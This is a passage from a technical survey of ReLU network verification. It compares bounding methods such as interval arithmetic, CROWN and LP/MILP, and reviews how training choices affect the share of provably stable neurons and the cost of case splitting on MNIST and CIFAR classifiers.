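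Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, call this the dependency problem. They compared naive intervals with symbolic propagation, which carries a linear formula for each neuron through the network. With input intervals 0.02 wide, a network of three layers with 50 neurons each had an average output width of 4.70 under naive intervals and 0.62 under symbolic propagation. With six layers of 500 neurons each, the widths were 35.15 and 0.08. The largest gap was 1,088.51 against 1.20, in a network of four layers with 1,024 neurons each.

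So the number of inputs per neuron matters as well as the number of layers. This probably explains part of the jump in the MNIST classifiers too, because their third layer is the first in which every neuron receives the whole previous layer's output. For the network with 1,024 neurons per layer, symbolic propagation took 0.092 seconds on a CPU and naive intervals took 0.058, so avoiding much of the looseness takes little extra time.

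### Linear bound propagation

The best-known method that keeps track of dependencies is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and works backwards from the neuron in question to the input:

1. Write the neuron's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
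2. For a lower bound, replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. For an upper bound, do the opposite.
3. Substitute the previous layer's weights, collect the terms, and repeat until only input features remain.
4. Read off the extreme value of the resulting linear function over the region.

The last step needs no search. If every feature can move by up to ε from the input v, the minimum of Σλ<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> + c is the expression's value at v minus ε Σ|λ<sub>j</sub>|. Weights of opposite sign cancel within each λ<sub>j</sub> before the formula takes absolute values.

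The three-neuron network from the previous section shows the difference. Within 0.1 of (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), neuron a = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5 lies between 0.6 and 1.0, b is inactive, and c = x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>3</sub> − 0.25 lies between −0.15 and 0.25. Add a neuron in a second layer with the pre-activation

d = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − ReLU(c) − 0.4.

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 0 − 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.05 and an upper bound of 0.6, so d looks unstable. The improved version gives the same lower bound, because c is not always active and keeps its interval. But a reaches 0.6 only when x<sub>2</sub> is 0.4, and c reaches 0.25 only when x<sub>2</sub> is 0.6.

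CROWN replaces ReLU(c) by its upper line, which joins (−0.15, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) and has the formula 0.625(c + 0.15). Substituting for a and c yields

d ≥ x<sub>1</sub> + 0.375x<sub>2</sub> + 0.625x<sub>3</sub> − 0.8375.

The right-hand side is 0.275 at the centre of the box and can fall by at most 0.1 × (1 + 0.375 + 0.625) = 0.2. Therefore d is at least 0.075, which proves it is stably active.

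CROWN needs the bounds of all earlier neurons to draw their lines, so it proceeds layer by layer. Each neuron it can't certify as stable has a gap between its two lines, and these gaps add up in deeper layers. A neuron certified as stable adds no error, because both of its lines coincide with the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues computed a robustness bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

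### Linear and mixed-integer programs for single neurons

Minimising and maximising each neuron's pre-activation as two separate optimisation problems gives tighter bounds. With the constraints above for all earlier neurons, each problem is a MILP, and solving both fully gives the exact range. If p may take any value between 0 and 1, each becomes a linear program (LP), which is much easier to solve and still gives valid bounds. For d, the exact minimum is 0.15. The LP gives 0.075, the same as CROWN, because the bound depends only on the upper line of one unstable neuron. In larger networks the LP can give tighter bounds than CROWN because it uses both lower limits, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, while CROWN uses a single lower line for each neuron.

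The drawback is that a network with 48,064 neurons can require solving 96,128 problems, and the problems for deeper neurons include more layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) concludes that even the LP version scales badly to deep and large networks, and Serra and colleagues rule out solving such problems for every neuron of a large network.

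*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) compared LP and MILP bounds on 96 MNIST classifiers, with a limit of one hour per bound. LP took far less time, and its bounds were usually close to the MILP ones. In the worst case, on a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative error of LP bounds grew exponentially from layer to layer, so LP only reduces the problem of depth.

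They also passed the bounds to a solver for robustness queries. With MILP bounds, the solver fully solved the most instances and did best on the deepest networks, while LP bounds brought more instances overall to within 1 per cent of the optimum. On shallow networks, even a very crude bound worked about as well as the others. That bound gives every neuron in a layer the same range from −M to M, so it can never prove a neuron stable. Some networks are evidently easy enough for a solver to handle without first proving any neuron stable.

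*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that adding LP to interval arithmetic raised the percentage of stable neurons by 5.5 per cent on average across 1,080 networks. On problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, the tighter LP bounds cut the solving time to a geometric mean of 0.57 times the original. They did not substantially raise the number of problems solved within the time limit.

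The MILP for a neuron has one variable p for each earlier neuron that has not been certified stable, and its worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Computing the exact range may therefore be practical when most earlier neurons are certified stable. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that a MILP solver can stop early and still return a valid bound, because it tightens a certified limit as it runs.

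### Stopping when the sign is settled

Proving that a neuron is stable only requires showing that its pre-activation never crosses zero. Once a lower bound of 0.1 is proven, finding the true minimum of 0.3 would not improve the encoding of that ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues use this in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening, which applies a list of bounding methods to each neuron, from fastest to slowest. With each method, the procedure first computes an upper bound and stops if that is zero or less. Otherwise it computes a lower bound and stops if that is zero or more. If the interval still crosses zero, it moves to the next method. Their list is interval arithmetic followed by LP, but they note that methods of intermediate speed could go between the two.

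On an MNIST classifier with 4,804 neurons at ε = 0.1, the procedure computed bounds in 3.44 seconds per image on average, compared with 7.66 seconds when LP was used from the start. Solving the MILP afterwards took 0.08 seconds, so almost all of the computation had moved from the search to proving neurons stable.

Tjeng and colleagues also tried computing the bounds once for all possible images and reusing them. The initial computation took 3,593 seconds, after which the bounds took 1.49 seconds per image. But fewer neurons are stable on the whole domain than near one image, and the average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. In this experiment, at least, proving stability again for every region took much less time.

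Xiao and colleagues used the same verifier with LP bounds, and building the program took a larger share of the time for their larger network. After training for stability at ε = 0.1, their smaller MNIST network took 4.98 seconds per image to build the program, including computing the bounds, and 0.49 seconds to solve it. Their larger network, with about 48,000 neurons, took 156.74 seconds to build and 0.27 to solve. Enough of its neurons were stable to make the search trivial, but proving them stable with LP was slow.

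### Removing certified neurons

Besides avoiding splits, certificates allow the exact reduction from the previous section, in which Zhong and colleagues delete inactive neurons and merge active ones. If a layer has k certified active neurons and the next layer has n neurons, the next layer needs only n weighted sums of those k outputs, so n new neurons can replace the k old ones. This makes the layer smaller when k is larger than n. Zhong and colleagues start at the last hidden layer, where n is the small number of classes, and work backwards, so each earlier layer feeds into one they have already shrunk.

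They can't use every available bound for this. Some verifiers tighten bounds by assuming that certain neurons are active or inactive, as happens after a case split, and such bounds hold only on part of the region. Zhong and colleagues therefore used CROWN and α-CROWN, a variant that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the result. They ran both on a graphics processor for 12 networks, with about 30 robustness queries each. These are four of the networks, with averages over the queries:

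| Network | ReLU neurons | Left with CROWN | Time (s) | Left with α-CROWN | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 0.14 | 901 | 3.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 0.32 | 3,230 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 0.64 | 7,449 | 10.97 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3.50 | out of memory | – |

CROWN made the 12 networks 10.6 times smaller on average, and up to 95 times smaller on single queries. The remaining neurons include the merged ones, so fewer of them are unstable than a reader might assume from the table. α-CROWN found somewhat more stable neurons but took several times as long, and Zhong and colleagues used plain CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

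These reductions sped up the verifiers much less than one might expect. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times as fast on the reduced networks and proved 11 more properties within 300 seconds. VeriNet, another exact verifier, ran 1.65 times as fast and proved 25.9 per cent more properties. Even on the CIFAR-100 network in the table, which shrank by a factor of 39.8, α,β-CROWN was only 2.52 times as fast. This is probably because such verifiers already avoid splitting on neurons they can prove stable, so a smaller network reduces the arithmetic but leaves nearly as many cases to check. The method also turns convolutional layers into fully connected ones, which can be slower to compute.

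Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation introduces floating-point errors, so the reduced network may differ slightly from the original.

### Reading a count of stable neurons

The second premise holds for a large share of the stable neurons. In 3.5 seconds, CROWN could certify enough of them to remove 97 per cent of a network with 286,820 neurons. Computation time becomes a problem for the neurons that CROWN leaves undecided, because the tighter tests require solving separate optimisation problems. These tests also work least well in deep layers, where the faster bounds fail most often.

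A published count of stable neurons is therefore normally a count of certified ones, which is a lower bound on the true number. The count depends on the bounding method as well as the network. On the fully connected MNIST network, α-CROWN left 91 fewer neurons uncertified than CROWN did on the same queries. Two papers that use different bounds can thus report different numbers of stable neurons for identical weights. A training method may also appear to create stable neurons when it has partly made existing ones easier to certify.

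Running the network on many inputs from the region would prove some neurons unstable, which would put an upper limit on the number of stable neurons. Few counts include this check, so a neuron that a paper lists as unstable may be a stable one that the paper's bounds could not certify.

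## How many neurons are stable in trained networks

Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLU neurons, a much larger network than exact verifiers had handled before. They attribute this to proving that most neurons were stable around each image and to ruling out many of the wrong classes before the search began. Their counts of stable neurons are the strongest evidence for the first premise, that most neurons are stable.

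### Counts in networks trained for robustness

Every network in these counts was trained robustly, which aims to keep predictions correct under small perturbations. Adversarial training looks for a damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the result. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper limit on the loss that any perturbation within the radius could cause. For some of the networks, that limit came from a linear program (LP). For another, it came from a semidefinite program (SDP), which generalises linear programs to matrix variables. The counts are averages per test image, rounded to whole neurons.

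| Training and network | ε | Neurons | Stably active | Stably inactive | Unstable | Stable | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | | |
| LP, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.1 | 4,804 | 1,553 | 3,130 | 121 | 97.5% | 1.89% |
| LP, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.2 | 4,804 | 3,203 | 1,486 | 116 | 97.6% | 4.23% |
| LP, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.3 | 4,804 | 3,991 | 662 | 151 | 96.9% | 11.40% |
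| LP, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.4 | 4,804 | 4,353 | 279 | 173 | 96.4% | 26.13% |
| LP, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.1 | 48,064 | 30,176 | 17,576 | 312 | 99.4% | 1.19% |
| LP, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.3 | 48,064 | 34,148 | 13,340 | 576 | 98.8% | 11.16% |
| Adversarial, convolutional, 3 layers | 0.1 | 4,804 | 3,383 | 875 | 546 | 88.6% | 0.96% |
| Adversarial, fully connected, 2 layers | 0.1 | 400 | 87 | 257 | 55 | 86.2% | 4.02% |
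| SDP, fully connected, 1 layer | 0.1 | 500 | 74 | 129 | 298 | 40.5% | 4.18% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| LP, convolutional, 3 layers | 2/255 | 6,244 | 4,185 | 1,687 | 371 | 94.1% | 39.14% |
| LP, residual | 8/255 | 107,496 | 96,122 | 9,468 | 1,906 | 98.2% | 72.93% |

At least 86 per cent of the neurons are stable in every network except the SDP network. The three highest shares are in the networks with 48,064 and 107,496 neurons, so size alone does not prevent a network from having mostly stable neurons.

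Most of the stable neurons in the larger networks are active, so activation sparsity does not explain these results. In the residual network, 89 per cent of all neurons pass their pre-activation through unchanged everywhere in the region, which makes the network nearly affine around each image. Across the four small LP-trained MNIST networks, as the radius grows from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.4, the number of stably inactive neurons falls from 3,130 to 279, while the number of stably active ones rises from 1,553 to 4,353.

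The networks with high shares of stable neurons at large radii are also poor classifiers. The residual network misclassifies 73 per cent of the test images, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing. A network that gave every image the same scores could have no unstable neurons, so the share of stable neurons means little without the test error.

The adversarially trained convolutional network supports the premise better, with 88.6 per cent of its neurons stable and an error below 1 per cent. Tjeng and colleagues conclude from the fully connected network that adversarial training alone is enough to make many more neurons provably stable, but both of their adversarially trained networks also had an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty on at least some weights. That penalty may explain much of the increase, since adding one cut the average number of unstable neurons by two thirds in the MNIST experiments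 of Xiao and colleagues.

### A training loss for consistent phases

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, compared several training methods on the same architectures and at several radii. Their own method encourages neurons to keep their phases under perturbation. For an image x and a perturbed copy x′, the consistency of a neuron n, written NBC(n, x, x′), is 1 if n has the same phase on both and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

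CE(f(x), y) − β · min<sub>x′</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> NBC(n, x, x′).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and y is the correct class. The minimum is over all x′ within the training radius, and β sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy.

Gradient descent can't optimize a count of matching phases, because the count changes only in jumps. So in each hidden layer, Liu and colleagues replace the count with the cosine similarity between the layer's pre-activations on x and on x′, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. They divide this by 2 for the smallest layer, by 4 for the next smallest and so on, because they expect strict constraints on wide layers to harm accuracy. For the output layer, they subtract a measure of how far the two predictions differ. Each training step first uses ten small moves to search for the x′ that makes the total lowest, and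 then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for matching phases. In the three-neuron network from earlier sections, the inputs (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) produce the pre-activations (0.8, −0.6, 0.05) and (0.7, −0.5, −0.15). The third neuron changes phase, yet the cosine similarity is 0.975. Neurons with pre-activations close to zero change phase most easily but barely affect the cosine similarity. The method also computes no bounds during training, whereas the ReLU-stability loss of Xiao and colleagues directly pushes each neuron's two bounds towards the same sign. Any gain in certified stability from the consistency loss is therefore indirect.

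### The MNIST networks

Liu and colleagues used three architectures for MNIST. M1 and M3 have the same layers as the convolutional networks with 4,804 and 48,064 neurons in the table above, and M2 resembles M1 but has larger filters. They trained each for a radius of 0.3 with four methods: the consistency loss, the ReLU-stability loss and two common kinds of adversarial training, known as Madry and TRADES. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. These are the average percentages of stable neurons:

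| Network | Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | TRADES | 72.0 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 99.0 |
| M1 | Madry | 84.7 | 65.7 | 40.7 | 98.2 |
| M1 | ReLU stability | 68.0 | 25.2 | 2.4 | 98.9 |
| M1 | Consistency | 84.7 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 98.8 |
| M2 | TRADES | 69.4 | 27.7 | 2.9 | 99.1 |
| M2 | Madry | 81.5 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 98.3 |
| M2 | ReLU stability | 65.9 | 20.5 | 1.4 | 99.2 |
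| M2 | Consistency | 86.6 | 68.0 | 53.9 | 98.9 |
| M3 | TRADES | 78.4 | 17.2 | 0.1 | 99.1 |
| M3 | Madry | 69.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| M3 | ReLU stability | 48.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| M3 | Consistency | 92.1 | 68.7 | 52.5 | 99.0 |

When M3 is trained with TRADES, most of its neurons are stable at a radius of 0.1, but almost all are unstable at 0.3, the radius for which it was trained. With the consistency loss, more than half remain stable at 0.3, and test accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points lower than with TRADES. On M1, ordinary adversarial training does about as well as the consistency loss at the two smaller radii, so the consistency loss helps mainly in the larger network and at the largest radius.

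The results for the ReLU-stability loss are hard to reconcile with those of Xiao and colleagues, who introduced it. In their MNIST network for ε = 0.3, the verifier left 28.6 of the 100 neurons in the third layer unstable. In the M1 network of Liu and colleagues, nearly 98 per cent of all neurons are unstable at that radius. Xiao and colleagues combined their loss with an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty and pruning, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the loss can achieve in its best form.

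The consistency loss also made M3 easier to verify at ε = 0.2. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 46.3 per cent of the images, compared with 2.3 per cent under TRADES, and the average time per image fell from 111.8 to 68.4 seconds. At ε = 0.3, however, the verifier could not prove robustness for any image on any of the four M3 networks. Even with 52.5 per cent of its neurons stable, a network of this size still has about 22,800 unstable neurons.

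Liu and colleagues also trained M3 first with the ReLU-stability loss and then with both losses. At ε = 0.3, 53.8 per cent of this network's neurons were stable, almost the same share as in the network trained with the consistency loss alone, but α,β-CROWN could now prove robustness for 38.9 per cent of the images. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same number of stable neurons can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

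### CIFAR-10 and the cost in accuracy

On MNIST, stability costs almost no accuracy, but MNIST is an easy dataset. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained three networks for a radius of 8/255. The largest, C3, has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. These are its stable percentages at four radii:

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
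| TRADES | 53.4 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 69.5 |
| Madry | 42.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 75.5 |
| ReLU stability | 44.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 74.1 |
| Consistency | 80.3 | 50.8 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 64.9 |

The consistency loss again produces the highest share of stable neurons at every radius, but its network is 4.6 points less accurate than the TRADES network and 10.6 points less accurate than the Madry network. Liu and colleagues write that C2 and C3 both keep over 50 per cent of their neurons stable at the highest radius, but in their results the figure is 65.3 per cent for the medium-sized C2 and 43.3 per cent for C3. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the MNIST format, the consistency loss keeps 43.8 per cent of M3's neurons stable at ε = 0.3, while the other methods keep practically none. M3's accuracy is 81.6 per cent with the consistency loss, compared with 86.2 to 89.3 per cent with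 the other methods.

To compare methods at similar accuracy, Liu and colleagues started from CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained for accuracy alone and fine-tuned them for a radius of 2/255. The starting networks are also the best evidence about ordinary training. Each cell gives test accuracy first and the stable share at 2/255 second:

| Network | Ordinary training | Consistency loss, small accuracy loss | Consistency loss, larger accuracy loss |
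|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 77.6% / 5.3% | 75.0% / 46.3% | 69.0% / 77.6% |
| C2 | 80.6% / 2.8% | 79.3% / 26.3% | 74.0% / 56.8% |
| C3 | 84.2% / 0.0% | 83.3% / 5.6% | 77.0% / 80.1% |

Almost no neurons are certified stable after ordinary training, even though 2/255 is a change of only two brightness levels in a pixel. In the smallest network, nearly half of the neurons become stable with a 2.6-point drop in accuracy. C3 needs a larger drop, since 0.9 points raises its stable share to only 5.6 per cent, while 7.2 points raises it to 80.1 per cent. At that lower accuracy, the consistency loss makes far more neurons stable than TRADES, which leaves 27.7 per cent of C3's neurons stable at 77.6 per cent accuracy.

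Varying β on C1 shows the same trade-off. Without the consistency term, the network reached 76.0 per cent accuracy, 4.8 per cent of its neurons were stable, and α,β-CROWN could prove none of the 50 test properties. At β = 3, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, 60.9 per cent of neurons were stable, and α,β-CROWN could prove 34 per cent of the properties. Raising β to 9 increased the share of stable neurons to 74.3 per cent, but accuracy fell to 66.0 per cent and the share of properties proved fell slightly to 32 per cent.

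Liu and colleagues also compared their consistency loss with SABR, a certified training method that builds on interval bound propagation, which uses bounds from interval arithmetic in the training loss. On C1 at 2/255, SABR made more neurons stable (87.6 per cent against 79.6 per cent) but was less accurate (59.6 per cent against 62.5 per cent). On M1 at ε = 0.1, the consistency loss gave both more stable neurons (89.8 per cent against 84.2 per cent) and higher accuracy (97.6 per cent against 89.3 per cent). The CIFAR-10 result is the fairer comparison, because 89.3 per cent is so low for MNIST that the SABR network was probably not well tuned.

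### Loose bounds and real instability

All these figures count only neurons certified as stable, so they may omit stable neurons whose bounds were too loose to certify them. The first hidden layer's bounds are exact here, and the SDP-trained network of Tjeng and colleagues has only one hidden layer, so its 298 unstable neurons out of 500 really do change phase within the region.

The same reasoning applies to part of M3, whose first layer contains 25,088 of its 48,064 neurons. If only 0.1 per cent of the whole network is stable under TRADES at ε = 0.3, nearly all of the first layer must be truly unstable. Some of the neurons in later layers probably count as unstable only because their bounds are looser. Unstable neurons near the input loosen these bounds, which can prevent them from identifying neurons that are stable. This may be why the stable share falls so quickly as the radius grows.

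The stable share of 0.0 per cent for the ordinarily trained C3, however, looks suspicious. About 52 per cent of the network's neurons are in the first layer, so this figure implies that nearly every first-layer neuron changes phase when pixels change by 2/255. That would be surprising, because first-layer filters respond strongly to many image patches, and such a small change should not reverse all of those responses. Liu and colleagues give the share only for the whole network, and only a layer-by-layer count could show whether it is right. Their ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the reported values of zero.

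Counting a network's affine pieces also helps distinguish changes in its behaviour from changes in how many neurons can be certified as stable, because the count doesn't depend on bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports both the stable share and the number of pieces for small networks with two inputs. With the strongest ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty, the stable share was on average 37.9 percentage points higher than without a penalty, and the networks had 0.28 times as many pieces, so they had become simpler. With the weakest penalty, the stable share was still 21.3 points higher, but the number of pieces was almost unchanged, while the neurons' computed ranges were about a quarter as wide. Much of the 21.3-point gain may therefore have come from tighter bounds on neurons that behaved much as before.

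### Stability over the whole input domain

Serra and colleagues avoided the problem of loose bounds by finding exactly which neurons are stable over the whole input domain. Their algorithm keeps one list of neurons that have not yet been active on any input tried and another of neurons that have not yet been inactive. It first runs all training images through the network, removing a neuron from the first list as soon as an image activates it and from the second as soon as an image leaves it inactive.

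A mixed-integer program then searches for an input that shows as many of the remaining missing phases as possible, and each such input shortens the lists. Once the solver proves that no input can show any of the missing phases, the neurons left on the first list are stably inactive and those left on the second are stably active. A network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 of these programs, and a modern solver can handle them in a single run by updating the lists as it goes. To find useful inputs quickly, the algorithm runs the network on inputs from the solver's linear relaxation.

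On CIFAR-10 classifiers, this method was 183 times faster at the median than an earlier one that solved separate problems for each neuron. It still doesn't scale to very large networks. Serra and colleagues increased the width and depth of their networks until most MNIST runs took more than three hours, and the largest networks had either two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100.

They used the results to shrink networks without changing any output. They could remove all stably inactive neurons, as well as any stably active neuron whose weights are a linear combination of those of other stably active neurons in its layer, since the next layer can compute that neuron's output from theirs. If a whole layer is stable, they could merge it into the next one. Some stably active neurons meet neither condition, so the share of neurons removed is a lower bound on the share that are stable.

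How much they could remove depended on the ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty. These are averages over five MNIST networks per row, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Weight of the ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty | Test accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.12% | 3.4% | 6% |
| 0.000125 | 98.01% | 9.2% | 17% |
| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% |
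| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% | 40% |
| 0.0004 | 97.28% | 23% | 38% |

Nearly a fifth of the neurons can be removed from a network trained with a penalty of 0.0002, which is as accurate as one trained without a penalty. For sufficiently large MNIST networks, Serra and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of neurons and 40 per cent of connections can be removed without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the share of connections that could be removed reached 56 per cent. A moderate penalty improved accuracy in 17 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture they tried, and in 14 of those 17, the more accurate networks could also be made smaller.

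Even so, the first premise is false for these networks if the region is the whole domain. On average, only 32 per cent of neurons in the MNIST classifiers and 41 to 42 per cent in the CIFAR ones kept one phase throughout the test on training images described earlier. The others changed phase, so even the tightest bounds could not show them to be stable, and a query about the whole domain would leave most neurons as candidates for splitting.

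Other common training choices can lower the stable share. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so the network has to spread its computation over redundant neurons. In the study of two-input networks, dropout lowered the stable share over the whole domain by about 20 percentage points and multiplied the number of affine pieces by about four. Since the number of pieces also rose, the neurons probably did become less stable, not just harder to certify.

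### Why training would make neurons stable

The usual classification loss has no term for phases, so it is not obvious why training should make neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that robustness is the cause. A robust network must respond little to small changes around each image but still tell different images apart. Neurons with fixed phases around each image help limit the response to small changes, and they can still help distinguish images because their phases can differ from one image to the next.

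Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. At ε = 0.3, the M3 network trained with TRADES classified 92.2 per cent of images correctly under a 100-step attack, and the one trained with the consistency loss classified 91.9 per cent correctly. Yet only 0.1 per cent of neurons were certified stable in the TRADES network, compared with 52.5 per cent in the other. At least half of the TRADES network's neurons must be truly unstable, so a network can resist attacks while many of its neurons change phase. The effects of these changes may be small or may cancel before they reach the output.

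Certified training encourages stability more directly, because its loss depends on a proven upper limit that is looser when more neurons are unstable, since each unstable neuron needs a relaxation. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving neurons away from zero, even if their instability would never have caused a wrong prediction. This fits the very high stable shares in the LP-trained networks. The SDP-trained network may differ because its limit comes from another kind of relaxation, which perhaps creates less pressure to fix phases.

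When Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius for the three-layer MNIST network with LP training at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable neurons jumped once the radius passed 0.102. Training had evidently moved many neurons only far enough from zero to be stable at the intended radius. The SDP-trained and adversarially trained networks they tested showed no such jump. The stability produced by certified training can thus be specific to the region for which the network was trained.

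An ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty stabilises neurons even though it does not target robustness. It shrinks the weights, so a neuron's pre-activation can keep the sign of a large bias on every input. If every weight into a neuron falls to zero, its pre-activation is constant and the neuron is stable on any region. This would explain why, in these experiments, only this penalty also stabilises neurons over the whole domain.

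### How far "most" holds

The six-layer MNIST architecture gives the clearest comparison, because both groups tested it at ε = 0.3. With LP-certified training, 98.8 per cent of its neurons are stable and its test error is 11.16 per cent. With the consistency loss, 52.5 per cent are stable and the error is 1.0 per cent. With TRADES, 0.1 per cent are stable and the error is 0.9 per cent. The two groups used different bounds, which may explain some of these differences. The bounds can't explain most of the gap between LP-certified training and TRADES, because both methods of computing them are exact in the first layer. Training can therefore determine whether nearly all of a network's neurons are stable or almost none are.

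More layers seem to reduce the share of stable neurons mainly when the training method does nothing to preserve stability. Under Madry training at ε = 0.2, the stable share falls from 65.7 per cent in the three-layer M1 to 10.0 per cent in the six-layer M3, though M3 also has ten times as many neurons. Under the consistency loss, the share rises slightly from M1 to M3, from 64.5 to 68.7 per cent. Under LP-certified training, the six-layer network also has the higher share.

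The first premise therefore holds for networks trained to be robust or easy to verify, as long as the radius is small. At larger radii it requires certified training or a loss that encourages stable phases, and on CIFAR-10 both came with considerably lower accuracy. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks do not satisfy it even at a radius of 2/255. Even when most neurons are stable, the number of unstable ones can be large. At its best, M3 has 92.1 per cent stable neurons but still has about 3,800 unstable ones, roughly twelve times as many as the LP-trained network with the same layers at the same radius.

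## Whether fewer unstable neurons mean fewer case splits

At ε = 0.2, the M3 network that Liu and colleagues trained with their consistency loss has about 15,000 unstable neurons, which allow about 10<sup>4,500</sup> combinations of phases. Yet α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 46.3 per cent of the images, with a limit of two minutes each. The number of possible cases can therefore greatly overstate the work, so the third premise, that fewer unstable neurons mean less work, needs evidence from running times.

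### From unstable neurons to cases

Suppose a verifier has certified all but U of a network's neurons as stable. Choosing a phase for each of the remaining U neurons makes the network affine, so the search for a counterexample becomes one linear program. The certified neurons add no constraints because their phases hold throughout the region. There are 2<sup>U</sup> ways to choose the phases, and every input in the region fits at least one of them, so 2<sup>U</sup> linear programs are always enough to decide the query.

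The number of activation patterns that occur in the region can be far smaller than 2<sup>U</sup>. In the mixture network described earlier, only 21 of the 1,048,576 combinations occur, and branch and bound can separate them with 20 splits. It needs no splits if its first bound on the output proves the property. But loose bounds can lead the search to examine combinations of phases that no input produces, so the number of occurring patterns is not an upper limit on the search, while 2<sup>U</sup> is.

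The ceiling applies only to verifiers that split on neurons. Others halve the input box along one feature at a time, and *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example in which this never finishes. The network has one unstable neuron and computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1, as x + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. After n halvings of x, the bound for the part next to x = 1 is (2<sup>n</sup> + 2)/(2<sup>n</sup> + 1), which is always above 1. Halving y as well does not help. Splitting on the neuron completes the proof immediately, since the output is y where y ≥ x and x everywhere else.

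Hjort and Rezine built a tool that cuts the input box along the boundary where a chosen neuron changes phase. In deeper layers the tool only approximates this boundary, so a cut can leave a third part where the neuron's phase is still unknown, and the search may not terminate. On the ACAS Xu networks, the tool needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, an established verifier that splits the box by halving the ranges of input features.

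### A training loss for stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues tested the premise directly by training networks with the same layers but different numbers of unstable neurons. For each ReLU with computed bounds l and u, their ReLU-stability loss adds the term

−tanh(1 + u·l),

multiplied by a small weight. The product u·l is negative when the bounds have opposite signs. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the term is close to −1 for a neuron whose bounds lie well to one side of zero, and close to 1 for a neuron whose bounds lie far out on both sides. The term is a smooth stand-in for counting the neurons whose bounds agree in sign.

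The smooth version's slope is greatest at u·l = −1 and almost zero by u·l = −5, so the loss has little effect on the most unstable neurons. A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 has a loss of −0.757, nearly as low as the −0.762 of a neuron whose range just touches zero. Training can therefore reduce the loss somewhat by narrowing ranges without making any neuron stable.

On MNIST, the smaller networks had the same layers as M1, and the larger ones had the same layers as M3. Xiao and colleagues trained all the networks adversarially and computed the bounds for the loss with improved interval arithmetic, or with naive intervals when memory was limited. They then ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Images that reached the limit count as 120 seconds in the averages.

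### The share due to sparse weights

Before adding this loss, Xiao and colleagues made the weights sparser. For a network trained with adversarial training alone, the verifier proved robustness for 19 per cent of MNIST images at ε = 0.1. Adding an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty raised this to 82.17 per cent, and setting small weights to zero raised it further to 89.13 per cent. The 19 per cent figure comes from 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the other two come from 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. These differences do not explain the gap, since the sampling error on 100 images is about 4 percentage points and the verifier had more time per image on the network that did worse.

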